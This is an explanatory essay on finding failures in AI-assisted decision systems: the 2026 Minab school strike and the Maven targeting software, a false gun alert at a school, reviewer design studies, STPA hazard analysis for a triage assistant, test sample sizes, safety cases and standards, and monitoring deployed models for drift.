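On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. According to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, Iranian state media put the dead at 168 children and 14 teachers, while Amnesty International put the total at 156 people, including 120 children. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children, and identifies the weapons as two American Tomahawks.

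US officials have said little on the record about what caused the Minab school strike. In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an investigation led by a general from outside Central Command (Centcom), which carried out the attack, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026). Officials have spoken openly about AI in the wider campaign, but their statements don't explain the Minab strike. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, quotes the Pentagon's chief AI officer on the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines radar, satellite images and other sources into one picture and proposes ways to attack a target.

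A United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The mission's report isn't binding. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* quotes a White House spokeswoman's reply that the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights".

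Most of what is known about the cause comes from unnamed people who spoke to CNN or Bloomberg. Many other outlets repeat those stories, so ten articles may amount to only two accounts.

The accounts agree that the target data were out of date. By 2016, satellite images showed a fence between the school and the base and a separate entrance for the school. An analyst noticed changes at the site and wrote a remark about them in 2019, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). The analyst's tool wasn't linked to the database the military uses to develop targets. Others reviewed the building several more times in the following years, but nobody updated the database.

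Three people told CNN that the targeting system flagged records as outdated and in need of review, and that senior commanders approved some strikes anyway. Two of them said the commanders did this for "expediency". Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, adds that analysts had reportedly updated mobile and more threatening targets before fixed sites.

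Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation told Bloomberg that the way people used Maven was partly to blame. The site went into the software with its old classification and came out as a recommended target for the first day. Work on target lists that used to take hours took several minutes. Some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though the officials didn't know why. Palantir replied that nothing pointed to a failure of its software, and that it was not responsible for the accuracy of the data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence. A person familiar with the matter said the company has since added a feature to Maven that looks for such flaws.

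Other unnamed sources say that AI was not to blame. According to Klare, officials told the New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign who blame the analysts who compiled the target lists. They say that the compound was probably on a list the US had built up over decades, and that AI might have prevented the strike, because even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school.

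These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. People failed to keep the record up to date, and the outdated record could have led to the same strike without Maven. If the officials who spoke to Bloomberg are right, the software contributed by leaving less time for doubts and giving some staff the impression that it was checking the data. These officials probably know more than the people quoted in March because they took part in the investigation, but they are just as anonymous and may have their own reasons for spreading the blame. Only the full report could settle how much Maven contributed to the strike.

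CNN and Bloomberg also report nearly opposite failures. According to CNN, commanders overrode warnings, which suggests time pressure and perhaps alarm fatigue, if many of the records carried the same flag. According to Bloomberg, staff took the absence of a warning from Maven as reassurance, which is automation bias. Both accounts could be true, since different people could have made these mistakes on the same day.

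Multiple human checks gave little protection because they weren't independent. If five reviewers each miss 10% of errors independently, all five will miss one error in 100,000. But if they all rely on the same outdated record, the last four add almost nothing. A civilian-harm team might have provided a more independent check, because part of its job is to map the civilians around a target. Centcom's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from such a team reviewed the site. The officials couldn't say whether a review would have caught the mistake. Target vetting, a separate step that checks the underlying intelligence, is optional. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that it's unclear whether anyone requested it.

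The investigators submitted their report in April, and it went to Centcom for review. It was still unpublished in mid-October. Hegseth's advisers planned to hold it back until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon's official position was that the investigation was continuing. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress contain provisions to force the report's release. It had still not appeared by early December.

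### A cancelled alarm in Baltimore County

Armed police responded to a false gun alert at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, even though reviewers had caught the error. On the evening of October 20, 2025, Omnilert software that searches camera footage for guns raised an alert about a 16-year-old student who was sitting outside the school after football practice and had been holding a crumpled bag of Doritos.

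The school district's security staff looked at the alert, saw no weapon and cancelled it. The principal, unaware of the cancellation, reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local police. Officers arrived in several cars, drew their guns, handcuffed the student, searched him and found nothing.

Omnilert said the system had worked as intended, because its purpose is to put an image in front of a person quickly. That is true of the software, but it describes the whole arrangement poorly, because the correct decision to cancel the alert changed nothing. As with the 2019 remark about Minab, the right information never reached the person who was about to act on the wrong information. The principal's caution was understandable, since ignoring a real gun would be far worse than making a needless call. A system designed for cautious users could withhold the alert from the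 principal until a reviewer has confirmed it, though this would delay the alert by perhaps a minute when the gun is real.

### What helps reviewers

One fairly easy measure is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists in *Who Goes First?* Those who first recorded a provisional answer agreed with the AI less often afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. The method therefore protects reviewers' independence but also leads them to reject some good advice. It makes most sense when the reviewer is about as accurate as the AI.

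In *To Trust or to Think*, an experiment with 199 online participants, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) compared ways of slowing people down before they accept an AI's suggestion. Some participants had to make their own decision before seeing the suggestion, some had to wait for it and some had to ask for it. These participants followed wrong suggestions less often than people who saw the suggestion immediately with an explanation. They liked the most effective designs least, which may be why few products include them.

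Explanations alone have helped people catch AI errors less than many designers hoped. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure (*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*). The clinicians' accuracy was 73.0% without AI and fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model. When the software also highlighted the parts of the X-ray behind the prediction, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two drops could be due to chance. Some of the highlights marked irrelevant parts of the image, but the clinicians mostly didn't recognize this as a sign that the model was wrong.

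Removing useless alarms works better than telling staff to pay attention. Boston Medical Center changed its heart monitor settings so that minor, self-correcting events no longer sounded an alarm, and required staff to respond to the remaining alarms. Whalen, Covelle and colleagues (2014) report in *Novel Approach to Cardiac Alarm Management on Telemetry Units* that audible alarms fell from 87,823 a week to 9,967, with no reported harm from missed events. The study only compared one group of wards before and after the change, but an 89% drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

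Practice with known errors can help people notice rare ones. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues gave volunteers short bursts of images in which targets were common, and told them after each answer whether they were right. The volunteers then missed fewer targets when targets became rare again. A hospital could give staff similar practice, with feedback, on a daily set of old cases, some with wrong AI readings. These cases would be kept apart from the live list so that nobody treats a patient because of a practice case.

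## Finding failures before deployment

Human reviewers miss many errors, so designers and operators try to find as many as they can before a system goes into use. They usually begin with a hazard analysis, which lists the ways the system could hurt someone, and then test for those.

### Checking the parts

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers go through a system part by part and list the ways each part can fail, what would cause each failure and what would happen next. Many teams then score severity, occurrence (how often the failure happens) and detection (how hard it is to notice) from 1 to 10, and multiply the three scores to decide what to fix first. Suppose a blood pressure cuff sometimes reads too high, which can hide that a patient is in shock. If a team scores this failure 9 for severity, 3 for occurrence and 6 for detection, the product is 162. These scores are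 judgements, and a team that scored occurrence 5 instead of 3 would get 270.

FMEA works well for broken sensors and crashed servers but is weaker when nothing has broken. In September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus landed in Warsaw on a wet runway in a crosswind. Its software used the weight on the landing gear and the speed of the wheels to determine whether the plane was on the ground. One side of the landing gear touched down first and the wheels slid on the water, so the software blocked the wheel brakes for four seconds and reverse thrust for nine. Two people died. According to Thomas (2018), an MIT engineer, the software operated exactly as designed. Airbus later lowered the weight threshold from 6.3 tons to 2 tons.

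System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) instead looks at control actions, the commands and decisions by which one part of a system controls another. This makes it better suited to finding intent gaps, which is one reason Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) chose it to analyse AI systems in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*.

### STPA for a triage assistant

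The standard guide, Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018), divides the method into four steps. Suppose an emergency department wants an AI assistant that reads each new patient's symptoms and vital signs and suggests a rating of "urgent" or "can wait". A nurse accepts or changes the rating, and urgent patients go to the top of the waiting list. The assistant rates a patient again whenever someone enters new vital signs.

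The analysis starts with losses, the outcomes the hospital wants to prevent. Here the loss is that a patient dies or suffers lasting harm. Two hazards could lead to it:

- H1: a patient who needs immediate care is in the waiting room and the staff don't know it
- H2: patients who could wait fill the treatment rooms while an emergency patient waits

Next, the engineers draw the control structure. The assistant influences the nurse, the nurse controls the waiting list, and the list determines whom the doctor sees. Information such as new vital signs and the nurse's corrections flows back. The drawing alone can reveal, for example, that nobody plans to measure waiting patients a second time, so the assistant would get no data showing that one of them is getting worse.

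In the third step, they ask when each control action would be unsafe. JASA's *UCA(Unsafe Control Action)の識別のコツ* (2025), from a Japanese industry association, explains the handbook's format for writing the answers down. Each entry states who acts, whether they give or withhold the action, what the action is, in what situation, and which hazard follows. For the urgent rating, the entries might be:

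| When it is unsafe | Unsafe action | Hazard | Test requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld | The assistant gives no urgent rating to an asthma patient who is close to respiratory failure but can still speak in full sentences | H1 | Correct ratings for emergencies that lack the textbook sign |
| Given | The assistant gives an urgent rating to a patient with a sprained ankle when only one room is free | H2 | A limit on false urgent ratings when the department is full |
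| Mistimed | The assistant gives an urgent rating 20 minutes after a nurse enters a dangerously low oxygen reading | H1 | A new rating on the nurse's screen within one minute, even on the busiest day |
| Stopped too soon | The assistant withdraws an urgent rating after one normal pulse reading, before a doctor has seen the patient | H1 | No withdrawal without the nurse's agreement |
| Held too long | The assistant keeps an urgent rating after a doctor has ruled out an emergency | H2 | An update as soon as the doctor records the finding |

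The last step is to work out how each unsafe action could happen. *Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) lists possible causes to check, including late or missing feedback, faulty sensors, conflicting commands and a controller with a wrong picture of the situation. The 20-minute delay, for example, could happen because the software collects readings only every 20 minutes, or because the nurse typed the reading into a note that the software doesn't read. It could also happen if the assistant updated its rating immediately but an older rating that a nurse had set by hand overrode it. Each of these causes needs its own test, and testing the model alone would find none of them.

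If the hospital adds a safeguard, the engineers repeat the analysis, because a safeguard can also do harm. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) gives the example of an output check that suppresses correct answers.

*From Silos to Systems* (2024) analyzed a sepsis warning system for premature babies and found twelve unsafe control actions in three control relationships. Only one involved the system's alarm. The other two involved the doctor's decisions to order a blood culture and to diagnose and treat, so testing the alarm's accuracy would have missed much of the danger.

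In every STPA study that *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) surveyed, the analysts treated each component, including any trained model, as a single block. Such an analysis can show that a wrong rating would be dangerous, but not which patients the model will rate wrongly.

### Language models as drafters

Hazard analysis is slow, so engineers have tried having language models draft it, but early results were poor. In MIT's *Using ChatGPT for STPA* (2024), none of the hazards ChatGPT produced for a satellite met the STPA handbook's definition. They were component failures, such as a processing unit that doesn't execute commands, which belong in an FMEA. *Large language models powered system safety assessment* (Kaya, Bovell and Sujan, 2025) similarly reports that ChatGPT and Gemini failed to use systems thinking when they worked alone.

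Other researchers are more positive about using LLMs for safety analysis. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, reported high accuracy on real analyses, although they were testing their own tool. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, concluded that ChatGPT might be inadequate on its own but, with careful design, could outperform human experts.

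Models have improved a great deal since most of these tests, so the early results may be out of date. But in *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026), a newer study of a related task, an off-the-shelf model that reviewed engineering requirements almost always missed incorrect ones and never identified an unnecessary one. The review *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) reports that language models speed up writing an FMEA but score severity, occurrence and detection inconsistently.

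Drafts can also be too precise. *Trust at Your Own Peril* (2025) describes a model that drafted a requirement for a ground vehicle to work between −20 and +60 degrees Celsius, without citing any standard or analysis for these limits. An engineer who accepts such a list of requirements may overlook conditions that aren't on it. The one-minute limit for the triage assistant would be just as arbitrary if nobody had asked doctors how long a patient with low oxygen can safely wait.

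Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, argues that this narrowing is the main danger of AI drafts. Engineers who start from a draft tend to think in its categories, spend their time checking what it contains, and doubt any hazard it left out. Managers who see a draft appear in minutes may also give them less time. In his model, a single engineer who reviews an AI draft finds this share of the hazards:

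share found = a + (1 − a) × s × h

Siddique sets a, the share the AI finds, at 65%; h, the share the engineer would find alone, at 85%; and s, the share of the engineer's ability left after these effects, at about 10%. The model then gives 68%, well below what the engineer would have found alone. If the engineer works first and then asks the AI what is missing, the model gives 90%.

Siddique says these values are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on s. With his other numbers, reviewing a draft does worse than working alone only if engineers lose more than about a third of their ability to find what the AI missed. He assumes they lose 90%. Some of his comparisons are also flawed. His figure of 88% for people and AI working independently assumes three engineers, and with one it falls to 84%. He also writes that starting from a draft would be harmless once the AI finds 74% of hazards,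 but his formula gives 84%. A draft could plausibly make engineers worse at finding what the AI missed, since wrong suggestions strongly swayed the radiologists in the mammography experiment, but nobody seems to have measured this in safety engineers.

*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) takes the opposite view. If a person finds 80% of hazards and an AI finds 70%, together they miss only 0.20 × 0.30 = 6%. As in the tumour example, this holds only if their misses are independent, and the person also has to search as hard as they would without the AI. If the AI found only 30% of the hazards the person missed, the total would be 86% instead of 94%, still more than the person's 80% alone. Both papers therefore support using AI to look for missed hazards after the engineer has finished. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) used a language model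 to generate scenarios for its own STPA, and recommends treating the results as candidates and not as a complete list.

### Four kinds of test

Hazard analysis tells engineers what to look for, and tests show how often it happens. Each kind of test suits some of the three families of failure better than others:

| Test | Biased model | Deployment error | Intent gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| By subgroup | Yes, for groups in the records | Only if the test uses the whole system | Rarely |
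| One change | Yes, if the bias depends on the changed detail | Sometimes | Rarely |
| Simulation | Only if the simulated cases are realistic | Yes, if it runs the real software | Yes, for situations someone thought to include |
| Shadow mode | Yes, for common groups | Yes | Partly, but not how staff will react |

A subgroup test calculates the error rate separately for each group of people or kind of case, as Li and colleagues did for children and adults. The test can't detect a problem in a group nobody recorded or show that the labels are biased.

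Error rates are also hard to estimate for small groups. If a model misses 10% of 50 cases, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 3% to 22%. Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If 20 groups have no real differences and each is tested at the usual 5% significance level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significantly worse or better, assuming independent results. A hospital can check for false alarms by retesting any group that looks different on new cases.

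A one-change test alters a detail that shouldn't matter and checks whether the output stays the same. Omar and colleagues did this with patients' income and race. Engineers can also change a school bus from yellow to white to see whether a model relies on color as a shortcut, or enter the same temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit to find some deployment errors. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time will pass, so it helps to add the reverse test, changing something that should matter, such as the oxygen level, and checking that the rating changes.

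Simulation lets engineers create situations that are too rare or dangerous to wait for. They could send 80 invented patients through a copy of the hospital's software in one hour and see whether the ratings still arrive on time. For a car, they could add the traffic that was missing from Waymo's parking lot test. Simulation is the best of the four methods for finding intent gaps before anyone gets hurt, because it shows what the system does over a whole sequence of events. *SayDo* (2026) tests AI models as robot controllers on hazards such as mixing bleach and acid, to measure a failure that text-based safety tests miss.

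A simulation contains only what its designers put into it. The National Academies study describes a racing drone that learned by trial and error and beat the Swiss champion by half a second. After a small change to the track, human champions easily beat it. Engineers who had tested the drone only on the original track would have had no warning. A June 2026 proposal for UN rules on automated driving, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require carmakers to document the scope and limits of each of their simulation tools.

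In shadow mode, the system runs on real cases, but nobody sees or acts on its output, as in Tuttle and colleagues' silent test of Epic's sepsis model. Shadow mode is the best way to find deployment errors because the data come through the same forms, interfaces and servers that the hospital will use later. It also shows how many alerts the system would produce per shift. If the supplier later changes servers, the results may no longer apply, though model equality testing can sometimes detect the change.

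Shadow mode can't show what people will do with the output, so it misses automation bias and alarm fatigue. It also can't always show whether the software or the person was right. Suppose the triage assistant rates a patient as able to wait, but the nurse sends him straight to a doctor, who treats him successfully. The hospital won't learn what would have happened if he had waited. Similarly, if driving software would have braked where the human driver didn't, the recording no longer shows the situation the software would have faced next.

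### How many clean trials are enough

A test without a single failure is weaker evidence than it seems. If a system fails with probability p on each case and the cases are independent, the chance of n cases in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To rule out a failure rate of p with 95% confidence, this chance must be no more than 5%:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

For small p, that means n must be at least ln(20)/p, or about 3/p. So if a test of n cases produces no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

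Demonstrating a rate below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 clean cases. If one failure occurs, the requirement rises to about 47,000 cases in total. The once-in-a-billion rate expected of some critical subsystems would take three billion clean trials, so testing alone can't establish it. At the other extreme, a scribe that made no mistakes on the two recordings in Ontario's procurement tests could still get up to 78% of visits wrong. (The 3/n rule doesn't work for such small samples, so this figure comes from the exact formula.)

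Finding failures that affect a small group requires a larger sample. If a group makes up 2% of cases, a random sample needs 30,000 ÷ 0.02 = 1.5 million cases to include 30,000 from that group. An emergency department with 60,000 visits a year would need 25 years to collect that many.

The cases also have to be independent. ChatGPT Health responded correctly all 128 times to the later set of emergencies, but those responses came from only eight vignettes. If the 128 had been independent cases, its failure rate there would be below 2.3%, but eight cases without a failure rule out only rates above 31%. Even the 31% limit assumes the vignettes were a random sample of emergencies, which they weren't.

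For the bound to hold, someone must also notice every failure, since an unnoticed failure would count as a success. The system must stay the same too, so strictly speaking, a new version of the model restarts the count.

Targeted sampling reduces the number of cases needed by drawing more of them from where failures are likely or especially harmful. A hospital that can identify the 2% group in its records needs 30,000 cases from that group instead of 1.5 million from everyone. Suppose the system fails on 1 in 100 cases in that group and 1 in 100,000 elsewhere. A random sample of 1,000 cases would include about 20 from the group and probably no failures. A sample of 1,000 cases from the group alone would include about ten failures.

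To get the overall rate, the hospital weights each group's rate by its share of real cases:

0.02 × 0.01 + 0.98 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.00021

That is about one failure in 4,800 cases, and 95% of the failures come from the small group. The calculation assumes that the hospital knows the group's true share of patients. At another hospital where the group makes up 6% of patients, the overall rate would be almost three times as high. The calculation also assumes that the sampled cases are typical of the group. Most importantly, it assumes that the hospital chose the right group to sample. Targeted sampling finds few failures in groups that nobody suspected, so it makes sense to keep some random cases in the test.

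### Making the case for safety

No single test covers everything, so developers in several industries combine their evidence in a safety case. This is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. For the triage assistant, the main claim might be that it is acceptably safe for adults at one hospital when a nurse approves every rating. That claim depends on others:

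- the assistant recognises enough emergencies in every group of patients, based on subgroup tests
- its ratings arrive in time, based on simulation and shadow mode
- nurses catch enough of the remaining errors, based on a trial with nurses
- the hospital will notice if accuracy falls, based on a monitoring plan

This layout makes gaps in the argument easier to see. A hospital that ran only the tests in the first two lines would have no evidence about its nurses. The stated use matters as much as the evidence, because this case would not cover children or a night shift when the software approves its own ratings.

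Engineers can check traditional software against a specification, but a trained model often has none apart from its data and training objective. In *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Kroll and Berzins (2022) ask what anyone could verify such a model against, and describe the AI assurance cases of the time as ad hoc.

### What the standards ask for

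Standards for road vehicles are the furthest along. On June 24, 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The rules don't cover driver assistance. They rely on a safety case rather than a single performance figure, according to a law firm's summary of the draft (Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers need an audited safety management system, credible test environments and evidence that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk (WAM, *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). They must also monitor the vehicles in use and equip them to store safety data.

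Under the first global rules for self-driving cars, a vehicle must drive at least as well as a competent human. As the dispute over Waymo and school buses shows, a car might do so on average but not in a particular situation, so the result depends heavily on how the manufacturer divides the comparison by situation. It's also unclear when the rules take effect. WAM reported that they would do so in about a month, but *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, in The Korea Herald, reports that a UN official expected January 2027.

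Manufacturers of machinery have less guidance on AI. The general standard, ISO 12100, dates from 2010. Designers following it identify hazards, estimate the risks and reduce them, first through safer design, then with guards and finally with warnings. A specification for AI in safety functions, ISO/IEC TS 22440-1, was still a committee draft when Siddique wrote about it in 2026. He objects that its annex on AI tools covers whether an output is right or wrong, but not whether an incomplete output that seems plausible stops engineers from looking further.

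The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, expects evidence that an AI system performs its intended function safely within a declared operational domain, meaning the conditions it is meant for. This evidence includes checks on the training data, robustness tests, control over changes to the system and a clear link to the aircraft's overall safety assessment. EASA proposed detailed guidance on November 10, 2025, according to the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). Unmanned Airspace reports that the guidance covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them, and that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply it to particular areas of aviation.

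### When the conclusion comes first

The company that writes a safety case usually wants to sell the product, and may have set a launch date before the writing starts. The writers then have to support a decision already made, so they look for evidence of safety and can easily overlook evidence of danger. Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, has criticised safety cases for encouraging this confirmation bias.

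The best-known example is the safety case for a Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people preparing the safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because the type had flown for 30 years. They treated it largely as paperwork and missed the danger.

This criticism applies to the UN driving rules too. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, the drafts rely more on the safety case, safety management and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks. This gives manufacturers more freedom to choose their evidence. Audits should limit that freedom if auditors look for missing evidence as well as checking what they receive. But developers can train a system to pass fixed tests without making it safer. *SayDo* acknowledges this risk for its own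 benchmark, and its author is building a set of unpublished tasks in response.

An operator can protect itself by paying someone to argue that the system is unsafe, and by deciding before the tests which results would stop the launch. For example, a hospital could commit to rejecting a triage assistant if it misses more than two of 300 test emergencies. Without a written limit, the hospital could easily find a reason not to count the third miss.

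## Finding failures while the system is running

A model that passed every test before launch can still become less accurate in use. Patient populations change, treatments improve and hospitals change how they record data, so an operator has to keep checking the system for as long as it runs.

### Three forms of drift

A model's inputs, X, can change, for example when a hospital starts to treat older patients. The outcome it predicts, Y, can become more or less common, as sepsis might after a hospital improves its wound care. The relation between the two, P(Y | X), can also change, for example if a new vaccine makes the same fever and cough less dangerous than they were in the training data.

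The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has a model that estimates each primary care patient's risk of going into hospital or dying within 90 days. It ranks the patients from 0 to 99, and several VA offices treat those at 90 or above as high-risk. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) applied the same model to about 5.5 million veterans a year:

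| | Scores from 2016 | Scores from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans who went into hospital or died | 3.8% | 3.0% |
| Sensitivity | 48% | 48% |
| PPV | 18.3% | 14.3% |

Positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alarms that were correct, held steady up to the 2018 scores, then fell to 15.7% for the 2019 scores and 14.3% for the 2020 scores. The outcomes for the 2019 scores run only to March 2020, so most of the drop came before the pandemic had much time to affect them. The lower PPV came with about 18,000 more false alarms a year.

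Two forms of drift occurred together. The outcome became rarer, and 19 of the inputs shifted markedly, including clinic visits, telehealth and blood tests. The rarer outcome can explain nearly all of the fall in PPV. Because the score is a rank, the model always flags about 10% of veterans, so

PPV = sensitivity × prevalence ÷ share flagged

Using the 2016 sensitivity of 48.4% and the 2020 prevalence of 2.97% gives 14.4%, almost exactly what Kolla and colleagues measured. They also retrained the model without the shifted inputs, and its performance drifted just as much.

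Kolla and colleagues did not measure whether the relation between inputs and outcome had changed. It may have changed, because some veterans who needed hospital care during the pandemic probably stayed away. If so, the label had become a worse proxy for illness.

A label can also change because diagnoses are coded differently. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* reports that calibration shifted over time for models of sepsis and delirium, whose labels came from discharge codes. Changes in coding are the suspected cause, since a kidney injury model with labels based on laboratory values behaved differently, but the study did not test this. Doctors can also redefine an illness, as they did with sepsis in 2016. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* gives this as an example of why long trials of AI can be out of date by the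 time they finish.

### Good ranking, wrong totals

AUC can miss drift because it measures only how well a model ranks patients. In the VA data, AUC stayed stable while the predicted risks became less accurate for the patients at highest risk.

*Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger discrepancy. The researchers trained a model on emergency visits to an Australian hospital in 2016 and 2017, then tested it on every visit from 2018 to 2023. The model estimates each patient's chance of admission, and the sum of these chances is the forecast of how many beds the hospital will need. The average AUC was 0.875, slightly better than the 0.860 on the training data. But the forecast was off by an average of 7.42 beds a day, in a hospital that admitted roughly 60 of its 208 emergency patients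 a day.

Retraining every six months cut the error to 4.02 beds. Retraining every three months did no better, and the error still grew over the years under both schedules. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* also reports better calibration with frequent retraining. The average gap between predicted and actual risk was 3.1 percentage points with weekly retraining and 5.2 without retraining.

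A hospital can look for changes in the inputs without waiting for outcomes. Williams and colleagues used the population stability index (PSI), which compares the share of patients in each category before and after:

PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

The PSI helps show what changed, but it's a poor guide to whether the change matters. By convention, a PSI of 0.1 to 0.25 is a moderate change and anything higher is a large one. If the share of patients arriving by ambulance rises from 20% to 30%, the PSI is only 0.054, although the hospital would notice the difference. In the Australian data, the PSI for the patient's main complaint was above 0.25 in all but one quarter. An alarm based on it would have been on in 2018, when the original model still did about as well as the retrained ones.

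### When a useful alert spoils the records

If an alert leads to treatment that prevents the outcome, the alert will look like a false alarm in the record, because the patient stayed well.

Suppose 100 patients with similar records each have a 40% risk of kidney failure if nobody intervenes. The hospital's software raises an alert for any risk above 30%. Doctors act on 80% of alerts, and treatment prevents half of the cases it is meant to prevent. The recorded risk is then

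r × (1 − a × e) = 40% × (1 − 0.8 × 0.5) = 24%

where r is the untreated risk, a is the share of alerts doctors act on and e is the share of cases treatment prevents. The alert spared 16 patients, but its PPV appears to have fallen from 40% to 24%. If the hospital retrains the model on these records, the model will estimate a 24% risk for such patients and raise no alert. Without the alert, 40 in every 100 get kidney failure again.

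Vaid, Sawant and colleagues simulated this in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care* (2023), using 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston. They kept sensitivity at 90% and varied how often doctors followed the models and how well treatment worked. After one retraining, a model that predicted death lost 9% to 39% of specificity, so it raised many more false alarms. A new mortality model also lost 8% to 15% if its training data came from a period when the hospital was using a kidney injury model. When the two models ran at the same time, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

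The wide ranges come from the assumptions, and nobody knows in advance which assumptions fit a real hospital. The result doesn't contradict the Australian study, where retraining helped, because nobody had used that study's model on patients, so it couldn't have changed their outcomes.

Feedback probably wasn't a major factor at the VA either. If extra care had kept many high-risk veterans out of hospital, outcomes should have fallen more among the veterans the model flagged than among the rest. The declines were similar, at 22% among flagged veterans and 21% among the others.

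Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* recommends that hospitals record which patients a model's predictions affected. Analysts can then try to account for the effect of any treatment that followed. Leaving the flagged patients out of the training data would remove many of the sickest people. Withholding the alert from a small random group and comparing outcomes is a cleaner method, but it is hard to defend once there is good evidence that the alert saves lives.

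### Adding up the misses

Even without drift, the miss rate varies by chance, so a hospital needs a rule for when to investigate. If it tests for a change every month at the 5% significance level, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) monitor combines evidence from one case to the next instead. Suppose a sepsis alert normally misses 10% of true cases, and the hospital wants to know if that rises to 20%. Each true case changes the sum by the logarithm of how much likelier the result is at the higher rate:

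miss: ln(0.20 ÷ 0.10) = +0.693

catch: ln(0.80 ÷ 0.90) = −0.118

The sum never falls below 0, so a long run of good results can't offset later misses. One miss raises it from 0 to 0.693, and six catches in a row bring it back to 0. The hospital investigates when the sum reaches 4.

At the normal miss rate, the average change per case is 0.1 × 0.693 − 0.9 × 0.118 = −0.037, and the sum stays near zero most of the time. At a 20% miss rate, the average change is +0.044, so the sum should reach 4 after about 90 true cases (4 ÷ 0.044). In practice, the average number of cases is nearer 75, because catches subtract nothing when the sum is already at zero.

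The choice of threshold trades speed against false alarms. These are approximate averages:

| Threshold | True cases until a real rise triggers the alarm | True cases between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55 | 600 |
| 4 | 75 | 1,800 |
| 5 | 100 | 5,000 |

A hospital with 500 sepsis cases a year and a threshold of 4 would detect the rise in about two months and get a false alarm every three or four years. That seems tolerable for one monitor. With 50 monitors for different models and patient groups, each tracking 500 cases a year, the hospital would get about 14 false alarms a year, and staff might start to ignore them.

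However, separate monitors for each group are useful. If the miss rate doubles only in a group that makes up a tenth of cases, the overall rate rises from 10% to 11%, and the average change in the main sum is still negative. A monitor for that group alone would respond after about 75 of the group's cases, or about 750 cases across the hospital.

### Outcomes that arrive late or never

The VA's model predicts events over 90 days, so a monitor that relies on whether those events happened is always three months behind. Other outcomes are never recorded. For example, a hospital can't count a missed case of sepsis if nobody diagnosed it.

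Suppose the hospital discovers only half of its misses. When the true miss rate is 10%, it records 90 catches and 5 misses for every 100 cases, a rate of 5.3%. If the true rate doubles to 20%, the recorded rate is 11.1%. The average change in the sum is then −0.028, so the alarm will hardly ever go off even though the system is missing twice as many patients.

Reviewing a random sample of patients who had no alert would give a better estimate, but it would take a lot of work. In the first worked example, 14 of the 851 patients without an alert had sepsis, so reviewers would have to read about 60 charts to find each missed case.

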